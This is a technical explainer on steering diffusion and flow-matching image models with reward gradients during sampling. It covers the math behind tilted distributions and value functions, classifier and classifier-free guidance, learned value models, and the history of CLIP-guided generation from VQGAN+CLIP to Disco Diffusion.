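# Gradient-based reward guidance during diffusion sampling

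## What does it mean to steer a diffusion model with a reward gradient?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, molecules or protein structures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. On its own, it produces samples that resemble its training data. Gradient-based reward guidance, without changing the model's weights, makes it produce samples that also score well on a numerical test called the reward, such as how confidently a classifier recognises a dog in the picture or how well the picture matches a caption. At each step, the sampler predicts the finished image, computes the reward of that prediction, works out which small change to the noisy image would raise the reward, and makes that change.

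Three other techniques serve similar purposes. Classifier-free guidance, the usual way to make an image model follow its prompt, runs one network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two predictions, so it needs no external reward. Selection methods such as best-of-n generate many candidates and keep the highest-scoring, which requires the reward's value but not its gradient. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that it produces high-reward samples without guidance during sampling.

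### Adding noise and removing it

Take a clean image x_0, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t ε

The noise level t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), so a_t falls from 1 to 0 while s_t rises from 0 to 1. The mixture x_t is the noisy sample. Many diffusion models keep a_t² + s_t² = 1, which holds the overall variance steady. Flow matching, the formulation behind newer image models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, uses the straight line a_t = 1 − t, s_t = t. The two have separate literatures and vocabularies, but *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that dividing x_t by a_t + s_t turns any such schedule into the flow-matching one, read at time s_t / (a_t + s_t). What follows holds for both.

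The network, called a denoiser, is trained to predict x_0 from x_t and t with the smallest possible squared error. It cannot recover x_0 exactly, because many different clean images could have produced the same x_t. Its best prediction is the conditional expectation E[x_0 | x_t], which *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) identifies as the minimum-mean-square-error estimator. This clean-image estimate, written x̂_0, is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, weighted by how likely each one is given x_t.

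For example, suppose each clean "image" is a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability. The estimate x̂_0 is then tanh(a_t x_t / s_t²). When x_t is 0, the estimate is 0, a value that no clean sample has. When the noise is nearly gone, the estimate is very close to −1 or +1. With real images, the estimate is similarly a blur at high noise and sharpens as t falls.

Theoretical work mostly uses another quantity, the score, ∇ log p_t(x_t). Here p_t is the density of noisy samples at level t and the gradient is with respect to x_t, so the score points towards places where noisy samples are more common. An identity called Tweedie's formula links it to the denoiser:

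x̂_0 = (x_t + s_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / a_t

Lu (2026) gives a short proof in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*. The density p_t is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on a_t x_0 for each clean image x_0. For a single Gaussian, the gradient of the log-density is (a_t x_0 − x_t) / s_t², which points from the noisy sample towards the scaled clean image. For the mixture, the gradient is a weighted average of these gradients, and by Bayes' rule the weights are the probabilities of each x_0 given x_t. So the score equals (a_t x̂_0 − x_t) / s_t², and rearranging gives the formula. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) derives the same identity for diffusion and flow matching together, and credits it to Robbins and Efron.

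Some networks output the clean image, and others output the noise, the score or (in flow matching) the velocity ε − x_0. Simple algebra converts each into the others, so one run of the network gives the sampler whichever it needs. For instance, the noise estimate ε̂ is −s_t times the score.

Generation begins with pure noise at t = 1 and moves down a list of noise levels. The standard deterministic rule, called DDIM, goes from level t to the next lower level u by

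x_u = a_u x̂_0 + s_u ε̂

At each step, the deterministic rule takes the current guess at the clean image and adds back slightly less noise than before. The older stochastic rule, DDPM, adds fresh random noise at each step and follows the score more strongly to compensate. Lai and colleagues describe a family of samplers between and beyond these two, all with the same distribution of x_t at every noise level if the score is exact. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Guide Your Flow* that accurate deterministic sampling usually takes 50 to 100 network evaluations per image.

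Large image models work on compressed images. An encoder compresses each image into a much smaller array, the latent, the diffusion model works entirely on latents, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into a picture. Most reward models take pictures as input, so if z_0 is the clean latent and D the decoder, the reward is r(D(z_0)). Its gradient must be backpropagated through the reward model, then the decoder, then the denoiser, which takes a lot of time and memory. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) trained a network to predict the reward directly from noisy latents. Replacing the long chain with this network made one common guidance method 3.7 times faster and halved its peak memory use. The formulas below write r(x_0) and leave the decoder implicit.

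### The rewards in use

Any differentiable function that gives a finished sample a number can serve as a reward. For images, a handful recur throughout the literature.

| Reward | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Class label | A classifier's log-probability that the image belongs to the chosen class |
| CLIP similarity | The closeness of the image and a text in the shared feature space of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions |
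| Aesthetic score | A predictor of how highly people would rate the picture's looks, regardless of any prompt; the LAION aesthetic predictor is the usual one |
| ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 | Models trained on people's choices between generated images, which score an image together with its prompt |
| Vision-language model | A larger model that takes in the picture and the prompt and rates how well they agree |

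People often add several rewards together. Huang and colleagues guided FLUX with a weighted sum of ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIP. Separately, they used a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model as the reward for prompts with detailed requirements about objects, positions and lettering. Restoration tasks can also be expressed as rewards. For sharpening a blurred photograph y, the reward is minus the squared difference between y and a blurred copy of the candidate image.

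The need for a differentiable reward is a real restriction outside vision. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* that much of the useful feedback in molecular design comes from physics simulations that have no usable gradient.

All the rewards in the table are also models built to score finished pictures, and most of the difficulty in the method starts with applying them to half-denoised ones.

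### The distribution that guidance aims at

"Raise the reward" cannot be the whole goal. The image with the highest possible classifier score need not look like anything, so the goal has to include staying close to what the model would have produced anyway. The usual way to write this down is the tilted distribution:

p̃(x_0) = p(x_0) exp(λ r(x_0)) / Z

Here p is the model's own distribution, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and λ is the guidance strength. At λ = 0 the guided distribution equals p. If +1 in the toy data set has a reward of 1 and −1 has a reward of 0, λ = 2 raises the share of +1 from 50% to 88%, and λ = 5 raises it to 99%. A sample of +3 keeps probability zero at any λ, however high its reward, because the model never produces it.

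Conditional generation is a special case. If r is the log-probability that an image belongs to class y, and λ = 1, then by Bayes' rule the tilted distribution is p conditioned on class y.

The exponential may look arbitrary, but it follows from a plain trade-off. Let q be any distribution over images, and suppose the aim is to maximise

E_q[r(x_0)] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward under q. The second is a penalty for departing from the model: the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average under q of log(q/p), which is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when q puts weight where p has none. To find the best q, take the logarithm of the definition of p̃, which gives log p̃ = log p + λr − log Z, and substitute it into KL(q ‖ p̃):

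KL(q ‖ p̃) = KL(q ‖ p) − λ E_q[r(x_0)] + log Z

The quantity to be maximised can be rearranged as (log Z − KL(q ‖ p̃)) / λ. Only the divergence depends on q, and it is never negative and equals zero only when q = p̃, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. λ sets the trade-off between reward and closeness to the model. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning often has the same objective, so the two approaches can be compared by how well they achieve it.

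### The exact guidance term

A sampler for p̃ needs the score of p̃ at every noise level. Mixing noise into tilted data gives the density

p̃_t(x_t) = (1/Z) ∫ p(x_t | x_0) p(x_0) exp(λ r(x_0)) dx_0

By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | x_0) p(x_0) is the same as p_t(x_t) p(x_0 | x_t). The factor p_t(x_t) does not involve x_0 and comes out of the integral, and what remains inside is an average over the clean images that could lie behind x_t:

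p̃_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t) E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t] / Z

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient removes the constant Z:

∇ log p̃_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇V_t(x_t), where V_t(x_t) = log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t]

The guided score is the ordinary score plus one extra term, with no approximation anywhere. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) states the same result with a text prompt carried through every expression. V_t is the value function, a name from reinforcement learning. Uehara and colleagues describe it as a look-ahead, since it summarises how well a half-finished sample is likely to turn out. (Many papers work instead with its exponential, under the name of Doob's h-function.)

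At t = 1 the sample is pure noise and carries no information about x_0, so V_1 is the same everywhere and a guided sampler can start from ordinary noise. At t = 0 the image is finished and V_0 is λ r(x_0). In between, V_t depends on the spread of possible outcomes. Lu notes that for small λ it is close to λ times the expected reward. The next term in the expansion is λ²/2 times the variance of the reward, so if two noisy samples have the same expected reward, the one whose final reward varies more has the higher value, at least while λ is modest.

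### Why the term is hard to compute

The expectation in V_t is over every clean image compatible with x_t, and in general there is no formula for it. The direct way to estimate it is to finish the sampling from x_t many times, average exp(λr) over the results, and differentiate. With 50 steps and 16 completions at each step, one picture would take roughly 20,000 network evaluations instead of 50. Even then the estimate may be poor, because an average of exponentials depends heavily on a few rare, high-reward outcomes, and 16 completions will often contain none of them. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, note that practitioners usually use very few completions.

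Cleverer algorithms can help only so far. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, studied which rewards allow efficient sampling from the tilted distribution when the base model's score is known perfectly. Linear rewards do. If λ r(x_0) is the inner product of x_0 with a fixed vector v, their formula for the guided score, in the notation used here, is

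v / a_t + ∇ log p_t(x_t + (s_t² / a_t) v)

This is the ordinary score at a shifted point plus a constant push, and it costs no more than unguided sampling.

For quadratic rewards, an efficient general sampler probably doesn't exist. Moitra and colleagues took the clean data to be uniformly distributed over strings of +1s and −1s of length d, a distribution whose score is easy to compute. They used a reward proportional to −(w·x)², where w is a list of d whole numbers. This reward is highest when the signs in x split the list into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. Whenever a split does exist, valid splits have at least 200/201 of the tilted distribution's probability, so a single accurate sample would almost always reveal one. An efficient general sampler would therefore solve NP-hard problems efficiently, which hardly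 anyone believes is possible. Computing ∇V_t efficiently would have the same consequence, because exact guided scores would yield an efficient sampler.

This worst-case result uses a contrived data set and coefficients that can be exponentially large, so the proof doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the coefficients. Moitra and colleagues also have a polynomial-time algorithm for the reward with the opposite sign, +(w·x)². *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) lists further positive results by other groups, all of which rely on extra structure or use a weaker notion of success. Photographs are presumably easier to handle than partition problems, but we still shouldn't expect a guidance method that is fast and exact for every reward. The methods in use all approximate ∇V_t.

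### One guided step

The simplest approximation replaces the average over possible images with the reward of the average image, using λ r(x̂_0) in place of V_t(x_t). Diffusion posterior sampling, a widely used method, is based on this substitution.

1. Run the network on x_t to get x̂_0 and ε̂.
2. Compute the reward r(x̂_0), decoding first if the model works on latents.
3. Backpropagate to find g, the gradient of that reward with respect to x_t.
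4. Add λg to the score and take the sampler's normal step with the result.

By Tweedie's formula, adding λg to the score moves the clean-image estimate by λ s_t² g / a_t and the noise estimate by −λ s_t g. Put both into the DDIM rule with the flow-matching schedule, and the new sample comes out as

x_u = (ordinary step) + λ · t (t − u) / (1 − t) · g

The push is proportional to the length of the step, t − u, and fades as the image nears completion. The factor 1 / (1 − t) grows without bound as t approaches 1, the noisy end, but g shrinks there too, because x̂_0 barely depends on x_t when x_t is almost all noise. Published methods often replace the whole factor with a constant or a hand-tuned schedule, so "guidance strengths" from different papers are seldom comparable.

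Step 3 makes guided sampling use more compute and memory than unguided sampling, which only runs the denoiser forwards. Guidance also backpropagates through the denoiser, the reward model and any decoder, and must keep their intermediate results in memory to do so. A classifier that accepts x_t directly avoids backpropagating through the denoiser, but it has to be trained on noisy images.

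## How does a classifier trained on noisy images guide sampling?

When the reward is a class label, a network can learn the exact guidance term directly. Suppose the aim is to draw images of class y, such as corgis. By Bayes' rule, the noisy samples that come from images of that class have the density

p_t(x_t | y) = p_t(x_t) p_t(y | x_t) / p(y)

Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x_t removes p(y), which doesn't depend on x_t:

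∇ log p_t(x_t | y) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log p_t(y | x_t)

The diffusion model already supplies the ordinary score. The other term is the gradient of a classifier's log-probability. Given a noisy sample and its noise level, this classifier estimates the probability that the clean image underneath is a corgi. A network trained to do this is called a noise-conditional classifier, and steering sampling with its gradient is called classifier guidance.

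The derivation is exact. With log p(y | x_0) as the reward and λ = 1, the value function is log E[p(y | x_0) | x_t]. The average inside the logarithm equals p_t(y | x_t), because the added noise holds no information about the label. For a general reward, the corresponding average over possible clean images has no formula. Here, a classifier can learn it by training on noisy images, because the usual cross-entropy loss is lowest when the classifier's output equals p_t(y | x_t) at every noise level.

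For example, if y is "positive" in the toy data set of −1s and +1s, the ideal noisy classifier outputs 1 / (1 + exp(−2 a_t x_t / s_t²)). Adding the gradient of its logarithm to the ordinary score gives (a_t − x_t) / s_t². This is the correct score for conditioning on "positive", because it is the score of a data set containing only +1s.

### From a general recipe to ImageNet

In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) introduced diffusion models and also showed how to multiply a trained model's distribution by a second positive function of the image. This function plays the role of exp(λr) in the tilted distribution. Each denoising step draws from a narrow Gaussian, so multiplying by a smooth function mainly shifts the Gaussian's mean. They used this method to clean up noisy pictures and to fill in a missing 100 × 100 patch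 in a photograph of tree bark. They trained no classifier and applied the same function at every noise level, but they also suggested a version whose effect fades to zero at pure noise, where the true value function is flat.

In *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) put the Bayes' rule formula into a continuous-time description of sampling and trained the classifier it requires. Training examples are easy to make by adding a random level of noise to a labelled image and keeping the label. Their classifier was a standard image network with the noise level as an extra input. They used it to steer a diffusion model trained without labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, so that the model produced images of a chosen class, such as cars or horses.

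The version that made the method famous came from Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, who applied it to the thousand classes of ImageNet. Their classifier was the downsampling half of the same kind of network as the diffusion model. They trained it on the same mix of noise levels, with random crops to reduce overfitting. Sampling then goes from level t to the next lower level u like this:

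1. Run the diffusion model on x_t to get the mean μ and variance Σ of the next sample.
2. Run the classifier on x_t and backpropagate to get g = ∇ log p_t(y | x_t).
3. Draw x_u from a Gaussian with mean μ + λΣg and variance Σ.

The shift Σg comes from a short calculation. The next sample should follow p(x_u | x_t) p(y | x_u), up to a constant. The logarithm of the first factor is −½ (x_u − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_u − μ), again up to a constant. If the step is small, x_u stays near μ, and over such a short distance log p(y | x_u) is close to a straight line with slope g. Adding (x_u − μ)·g to the quadratic and completing the square gives another Gaussian, with the same variance and its mean at μ + Σg. (Strictly, the calculation takes the slope at μ and the algorithm takes it at x_t, which makes little difference when steps are short.)

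A deterministic sampler such as DDIM has no step variance, so this rule would have no effect on it. For DDIM, Dhariwal and Nichol instead worked from the score and subtracted s_t g from the noise estimate.

### Why the gradient needed turning up

Dhariwal and Nichol needed λ larger than 1 to guide an ImageNet model trained without labels, although according to the derivation λ = 1 should be enough. At λ = 1, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but they didn't look like that class at all. At larger values, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images matched the class.

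They explained the effect of the larger scale through the identity λ ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(y | x)^λ. Multiplying the gradient by λ raises the classifier's probability to the power λ, which favours images to which the classifier assigns a high probability of class y. Suppose the diffusion model considers two images equally likely, and the classifier gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. Under the target distribution, the first image is 1.5 times as likely as the second at λ = 1 and about 58 times as likely at λ = 10. A larger scale therefore makes the samples more typical of their class and less varied.

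The table gives their results on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images, and lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of real ones. Recall, which measures variety, is the share of real images that fall within the region of generated ones.

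| Diffusion model | λ | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | no guidance | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

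The FID of 4.59 was a record in 2021. BigGAN-deep, the strongest rival of the older GAN type, had an FID of 6.95 and a recall of only 0.28. The comparison in the table that still matters is between a model trained without labels and guided at λ = 1, which had an FID of 33.03, and an unguided model trained with labels, which had an FID of 10.94. By Bayes' rule, the two have the same target distribution. The diffusion models may account for some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from errors in the classifier's gradient. Cross-entropy training fits the classifier's probabilities, not their gradients, and two functions with similar values can have quite different gradients.

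The best setting, λ = 1 on a model already conditioned on the class, also uses the label twice, so its nominal target is p(x) p(y | x)², the same as for λ = 2 on a model trained without labels. The best λ varied with resolution and sampler. With 250 random steps, it was 0.5 at 128 × 128 and 4 at 512 × 512. With 25 DDIM steps at 512 × 512, it was 9.

The power-of-λ account is also only approximate unless λ = 1, and people mostly used other values. The exact guidance term is the gradient of log E[p(y | x_0)^λ | x_t], which averages a power, whereas scaling the classifier's gradient by λ takes the power of an average. In the toy data set, every clean sample has a probability of 1 or 0, so raising it to a power changes nothing, and the correct guidance term is the unscaled gradient whatever λ is. Scaling it by λ changes the clean-image estimate from x̂_0 to x̂_0 + λ(1 − x̂_0). At x_t = 0 and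 λ = 10, the guided estimate is 10, although the largest value in the data set is 1. The excess disappears as the classifier becomes certain, but until then the sampler follows a direction that does not correspond to any noised version of the target.

### The price of a noisy classifier

The main obstacle to classifier guidance is that each new condition needs its own noise-trained network and its own labelled data. Thousands of good classifiers exist for clean images, but none can be used in this algorithm as it stands. Computation was a smaller obstacle. At 256 × 256, Dhariwal and Nichol used 46 GPU-days to train the classifier and 916 to train the diffusion model, and a classifier trained for 14 GPU-days did nearly as well.

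Prediction also gets harder as noise increases. Part of this is harmless, because a nearly pure-noise image contains little information about its class, so even an ideal classifier would predict close to the base rates and have a small gradient. But the sampler determines the image's overall layout at these noise levels, so errors in the small gradient can steer it toward the wrong layout.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, raised a different worry, that guided samples might score well on FID and similar measures partly by fooling the classifier those measures rely on. Following a classifier's gradient is also how one builds an adversarial example, an image altered to fool a classifier. To find out whether this was happening, they looked for a way to get the same effect without a classifier.

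Their starting point was Bayes' rule turned round:

∇ log p_t(y | x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t | y) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)

The right-hand side contains only scores, and one diffusion model can supply both. During training they hid the label from the network some of the time (10% or 20% worked equally well), so it learned to denoise with and without it. At sampling time they combined the two noise estimates as

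(1 + w) ε̂(x_t, y) − w ε̂(x_t)

where w does the work of λ on a model that already knows the label. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 this brought the FID down to 2.43, against 2.97 for classifier guidance, which suggests that the earlier gains weren't just a fooled classifier. The method does run the large network twice per step. With the number of steps halved to make up for that, its FID was 3.04, slightly worse than the classifier's.

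Classifier-free guidance had a larger advantage for text, because a classifier can't have one output for every possible caption. Dhariwal and Nichol had suggested guiding with a version of CLIP trained on noisy images, which OpenAI later tried with its text-to-image model GLIDE. Classifier-free guidance instead makes the caption an input to the diffusion model and sometimes blanks it out during training. Classifier-free guidance is still standard. In *VaLoP*, Kim (2026) used it with Stable Diffusion 3.5, at the equivalent of w = 3.5, and added reward gradients.

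### Learned value functions

Classifier-free guidance only covers conditions that the generator saw in training. These usually don't include aesthetic scores or models of human preference, so guidance with such rewards has returned to networks trained on noisy images, now called value functions. Training is almost the same as for a classifier. Noise is added to a clean image, and a network V(x_t, t) learns to predict the clean image's reward from the noisy version by minimising the squared error. The prediction that minimises this error is E[r(x_0) | x_t], the expected reward of the finished image given the noisy one.

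This is slightly less than classifier guidance offers, because λ times the expected reward is only the small-λ approximation to the exact value function.

*Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to models that generate actions, and defines the value of a partly denoised action as the expected value of the clean action that results. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar network to give feedback during fine-tuning, because estimates of the clean image made early in denoising are blurry and unlike the images the usual reward models were trained on.

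Reward models score images well because they were trained at very large scale on clean images, and repeating that training on noisy latents for each generator would be too expensive. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* avoids this by using a small new layer to connect the first layers of the diffusion model, which can already process noisy latents, to the last layers of the reward model, which can already score images.

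The method chooses where to cut by exhaustive search. For each candidate pair of layers, it fits a linear map from the diffusion model's features of a noisy latent to the reward model's features of the clean image, then picks the pair with the smallest error. The fit has a closed-form solution, so trying many pairs takes little compute. A short training run then adjusts the connecting layer and the reward layers while the diffusion layers stay frozen. It uses the original reward model's score for the clean image as the target, so it needs no human labels. Search and training together took 7 to 10 GPU-hours at 512 × 512 and 24 to 32 at 1024 × 1024.

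The stitched networks keep most of their accuracy until the noise is heavy. On one benchmark, the original HPSv3, a preference model built on a vision-language model, matches human preferences between images 85.5% of the time. Its stitched version matches them 84.5% of the time at noise level 0.5 and 75.7% at 0.9.

The value model replaces the reward of the clean-image estimate as the source of guidance. This made guidance 3.7 times faster for the aesthetic score and 3.2 times faster for HPSv2. The effect on quality is less certain, because Kim repeated the comparison with the published value models and got less favourable results. The table shows both sets of results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium guided by HPSv2. ImageReward is a held-out reward, and GenEval checks whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear in the image.

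| Measure | Unguided | Clean-image estimate | Stitched value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, original test | 0.283 | 0.335 | 0.348 |
| ImageReward, original test | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.22 |
| HPSv2, Kim's test | 0.286 | 0.361 | 0.366 |
| ImageReward, Kim's test | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| GenEval, Kim's test | 0.694 | 0.711 | 0.647 |
| Seconds per image, Kim's test | no figure | 54.5 | 17.8 |

Kim reproduced the speed and the ImageReward gain but found almost no gain in the target reward, and the images matched their prompts less well than without guidance. On FLUX, the stitched model had a lower HPSv2 score than the clean-image estimate (0.314 against 0.320). Kim was testing a competing method, but used the official code and models.

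Kim also has an explanation, which starts from a formula for the gradient of the expected reward. In the notation used here it is

∇ E[r(x_0) | x_t] = (a_t / s_t²) Cov[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t]

The covariance measures how each pixel of the possible clean images changes as their reward goes up. The stitched model learned it from a fixed collection of photographs and generated pictures, with an empty prompt, while the generator produces images for a particular prompt. This mismatch hardly matters at low noise, because x_t leaves little uncertainty about the clean image. At high noise, x_t contains little information about the clean image, and the gradient points towards features that get a high reward among the training pictures, which may differ from those that do among the images the generator would make. Training on the generator's own samples would remove the mismatch, but the reward of a single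 sample would then be a very noisy training target at high noise levels.

Kim's own method keeps the stitched model but first takes one deterministic step from noise level t to 0.6t. It computes the value gradient there and backpropagates it through the step to x_t. In the same test, this raised HPSv2 to 0.382 and GenEval to 0.726, at 30.4 seconds per image. A small extra network that predicts the result of the backpropagation cut the time to 15.4 seconds, with HPSv2 at 0.387 and GenEval at 0.702. A step of length zero would give ordinary value guidance, and a step all the way to t = 0 would give the clean-image estimate. HPSv2 was highest when the step ended between 0.6t and 0.8t, and fell towards both extremes.

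## How was CLIP used to steer image generation in 2021 and 2022?

An ordinary classifier can't score every possible caption, so in 2021 programmers and artists turned to CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI that measures how well any caption fits any image. They used the gradient of this score to steer generators that had never been trained on captions, so CLIP's reward was the system's only source of information about language.

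### A reward for any sentence

CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which output vectors of the same length. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) summarises how OpenAI trained CLIP. Each training step takes a batch of captioned images and computes the dot product f(x)·g(c) for the pairings of image x and caption c. The loss raises the dot product for true pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones.

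This training makes CLIP a kind of classifier. Suppose an image x comes with several captions, one written for it and the others picked at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption c is the right one is proportional to p(c | x) / p(c). CLIP's loss is a cross-entropy on this choice and on the reverse choice of an image for a caption. With ideal encoders, the dot product times a learned scale therefore equals log p(c | x) − log p(c), plus a constant. Only the first term depends on the image, so the gradient of the scaled dot product with respect to x is ∇ log p(c | x). Classifier guidance uses the same gradient, except that here c can be any sentence.

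The real CLIP only approximates this, and OpenAI trained it on clean pictures.

### VQGAN+CLIP

The first systems to use this gradient steered GANs, not diffusion models. Several groups built such systems, as did Ryan Murdock with a program called The Big Sleep. The one that spread most widely was Katherine Crowson's VQGAN+CLIP, which has been public since April 2021. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and notes that Murdock developed a very similar combination at the same time but did not release it.

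VQGAN is an image autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a grid of vectors, a codebook step replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, and a decoder turns the grid back into a picture. VQGAN+CLIP leaves all the networks' weights alone and adjusts the grid, z:

1. Start with a z that encodes random pixels or, for editing, an existing picture.
2. Decode z into an image.
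3. Make many altered copies of the image by cropping, flipping, tilting and recolouring it at random and adding a little noise.
4. Run CLIP on every copy and average the squared angle between the copies' vectors and the prompt's vector.
5. Backpropagate this average to z, adjust z to reduce it, and return to step 2.

Crowson and colleagues ran 400 rounds of optimization per image. The codebook step replaces each vector with its nearest codebook entry. A small change in a vector usually leaves that entry the same, so the step has no useful gradient of its own, and the backward pass copies the incoming gradient through it unchanged.

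Step 3 matters most for the result. Crowson and colleagues found that the gradient from a single unaltered image was very noisy, so they averaged over altered copies, since flips and small shifts in colour or viewpoint rarely change what a picture shows. A random crop can cut out the main object, but they found this caused no problems in practice. In their comparisons, random shifts and rotations reduced clutter and duplicated objects, changes of perspective made the 3D geometry more consistent, and adding noise separated the foreground from the background.

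CLIP's gradient is "noisy" in the sense that it changes erratically with tiny changes to the image, although it involves no randomness for a fixed image. An optimiser that can freely set every vector in the grid can then find textures that raise the score at one exact position and scale but look like nothing to a person. Such textures tend to stop raising the score when the picture moves by a few pixels, whereas a recognisable dog still looks like a dog.

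Augmentation left some stray texture, so Crowson and colleagues also added a penalty proportional to the mean square of z. The penalty pushes uninformative parts of the grid towards zero, and they relaxed it as the run went on. Apart from the decoder, it is the method's only explicit restraint. VQGAN+CLIP searches for one high-scoring image rather than sampling from a tilted distribution.

The method was slow but needed no training. One image took 188 seconds on a V100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 10 seconds for the small public version of GLIDE. That version of GLIDE took roughly 19,200 V100-hours to train. The method also fitted on Google Colab's free GPUs. By early 2022, more than a dozen commercial apps offered it, and people had used it over 10 million times on a handful of websites. Many users stopped a run early, painted over the parts they disliked and restarted from the edited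 picture.

### CLIP-guided diffusion

Later in 2021, Crowson replaced VQGAN with a diffusion model. Her 256 × 256 notebook used OpenAI's unconditional ImageNet model, according to nerdyrodent's *CLIP-Guided-Diffusion*. The only model available for 512 × 512 images required a class label. According to Crowson's notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, the 512 × 512 model is OpenAI's, trained for another 8,100 steps so that it no longer needed a label.

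The denoiser now provided much of the constraint that VQGAN+CLIP had lacked, because each step also pulls the sample towards real photographs. But CLIP had to score images that were still full of noise, and nobody outside OpenAI had a version trained for that. The notebooks therefore cleaned up each noisy image before scoring it with CLIP.

The code survives in copies of Disco Diffusion, the best-known descendant of Crowson's notebooks. htoyryla's *Basic disco diffusion with masks* (2022) contains version 5.4 with one user's additions, and OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.guider* is a tidier port. At each step, both compute the clean-image estimate x̂_0 and give CLIP this blend:

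b_t = s_t x̂_0 + (1 − s_t) x_t

The blend is almost entirely the clean-image estimate near the start of sampling, when s_t is close to 1, and almost entirely the noisy sample near the end, when that sample has little noise left. The noise that x_t adds to the blend has a standard deviation of s_t (1 − s_t), which is never more than 0.25 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. CLIP therefore always receives an image with fairly little noise, although the image is blurry early in sampling.

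The blend also changes the gradient. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to b_t, and J the denoiser Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of x̂_0 with respect to x_t. The gradient that reaches the noisy sample is

s_t Jᵀg + (1 − s_t) g

Only the first part of the gradient passes back through the denoiser. To reduce the computation this required, Crowson trained a small secondary diffusion model solely to denoise images for CLIP. Backpropagation ran through this small model, while the large one generated the image.

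CLIP accepts small square pictures, 224 pixels across in the most common versions, so random crops also allowed it to process details at a larger scale. By default, OpenMMLab's port uses 12 views of the whole picture and 4 close-ups for the first 400 of 1,000 noise levels, then 4 whole views and 12 close-ups. This suits diffusion, which forms the layout first and the details later. The port draws four such sets per step, so each CLIP model scores 64 views at each step. Some of the views are in greyscale, to bring out shapes and edges.

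The notebooks added several penalties to the CLIP loss. The table compares the default weights in OpenMMLab's port with those in *clip guided diffusion*, a command-line tool by Clay Mullis (afiaka87).

| Term | What it measures | Mullis's tool | OpenMMLab's port |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP loss | Squared angle between the views and the prompt | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Smoothness | Squared differences between neighbouring pixels | 150 | 0 |
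| Range | Squared excess of pixel values beyond −1 and 1 | 50 | 150 |
| Saturation | Average excess of pixel values beyond −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

The smoothness penalty is meant to reduce high-frequency speckle, and the other two are meant to reduce glaring colours. All of this was trial and error, and in both copies of the Disco code the range penalty has no effect at any weight. The program differentiates the penalties with respect to the blend, but the range penalty is a function of x̂_0, which is an input to the blend and doesn't depend on it, so the penalty's gradient is zero.

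Finally, the code caps the gradient's root-mean-square value (at 0.05 in the port) by scaling down the whole gradient when it exceeds the limit. If the calculation fails numerically, the sampler takes that step without guidance. While the cap is active, raising the CLIP weight changes the balance between CLIP and the penalties but doesn't make the overall guidance stronger.

### Disco Diffusion

Other people began modifying Crowson's notebook almost immediately. Daniel Russell found settings that worked in 15 to 100 steps instead of 1,000. A contributor called Vark added support for using several CLIP models together. This probably helped for much the same reason as the crops did, since a texture that fools one network may not fool another.

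According to the Disco Diffusion changelog, an artist known as Somnai released the first version on 29 October 2021, with a friendlier interface and saved settings. Somnai added Crowson's secondary model in November and, on 24 December, the scheme of whole views and close-ups contributed by Dango233. Adam Letts added 3D animation in February 2022. By July the notebook included diffusion models trained for pixel art and watercolours. The project's own description is "a frankensteinian amalgamation of notebooks, models and techniques". The last changelog entry, a fix to the animation mode, is dated 31 December 2022.

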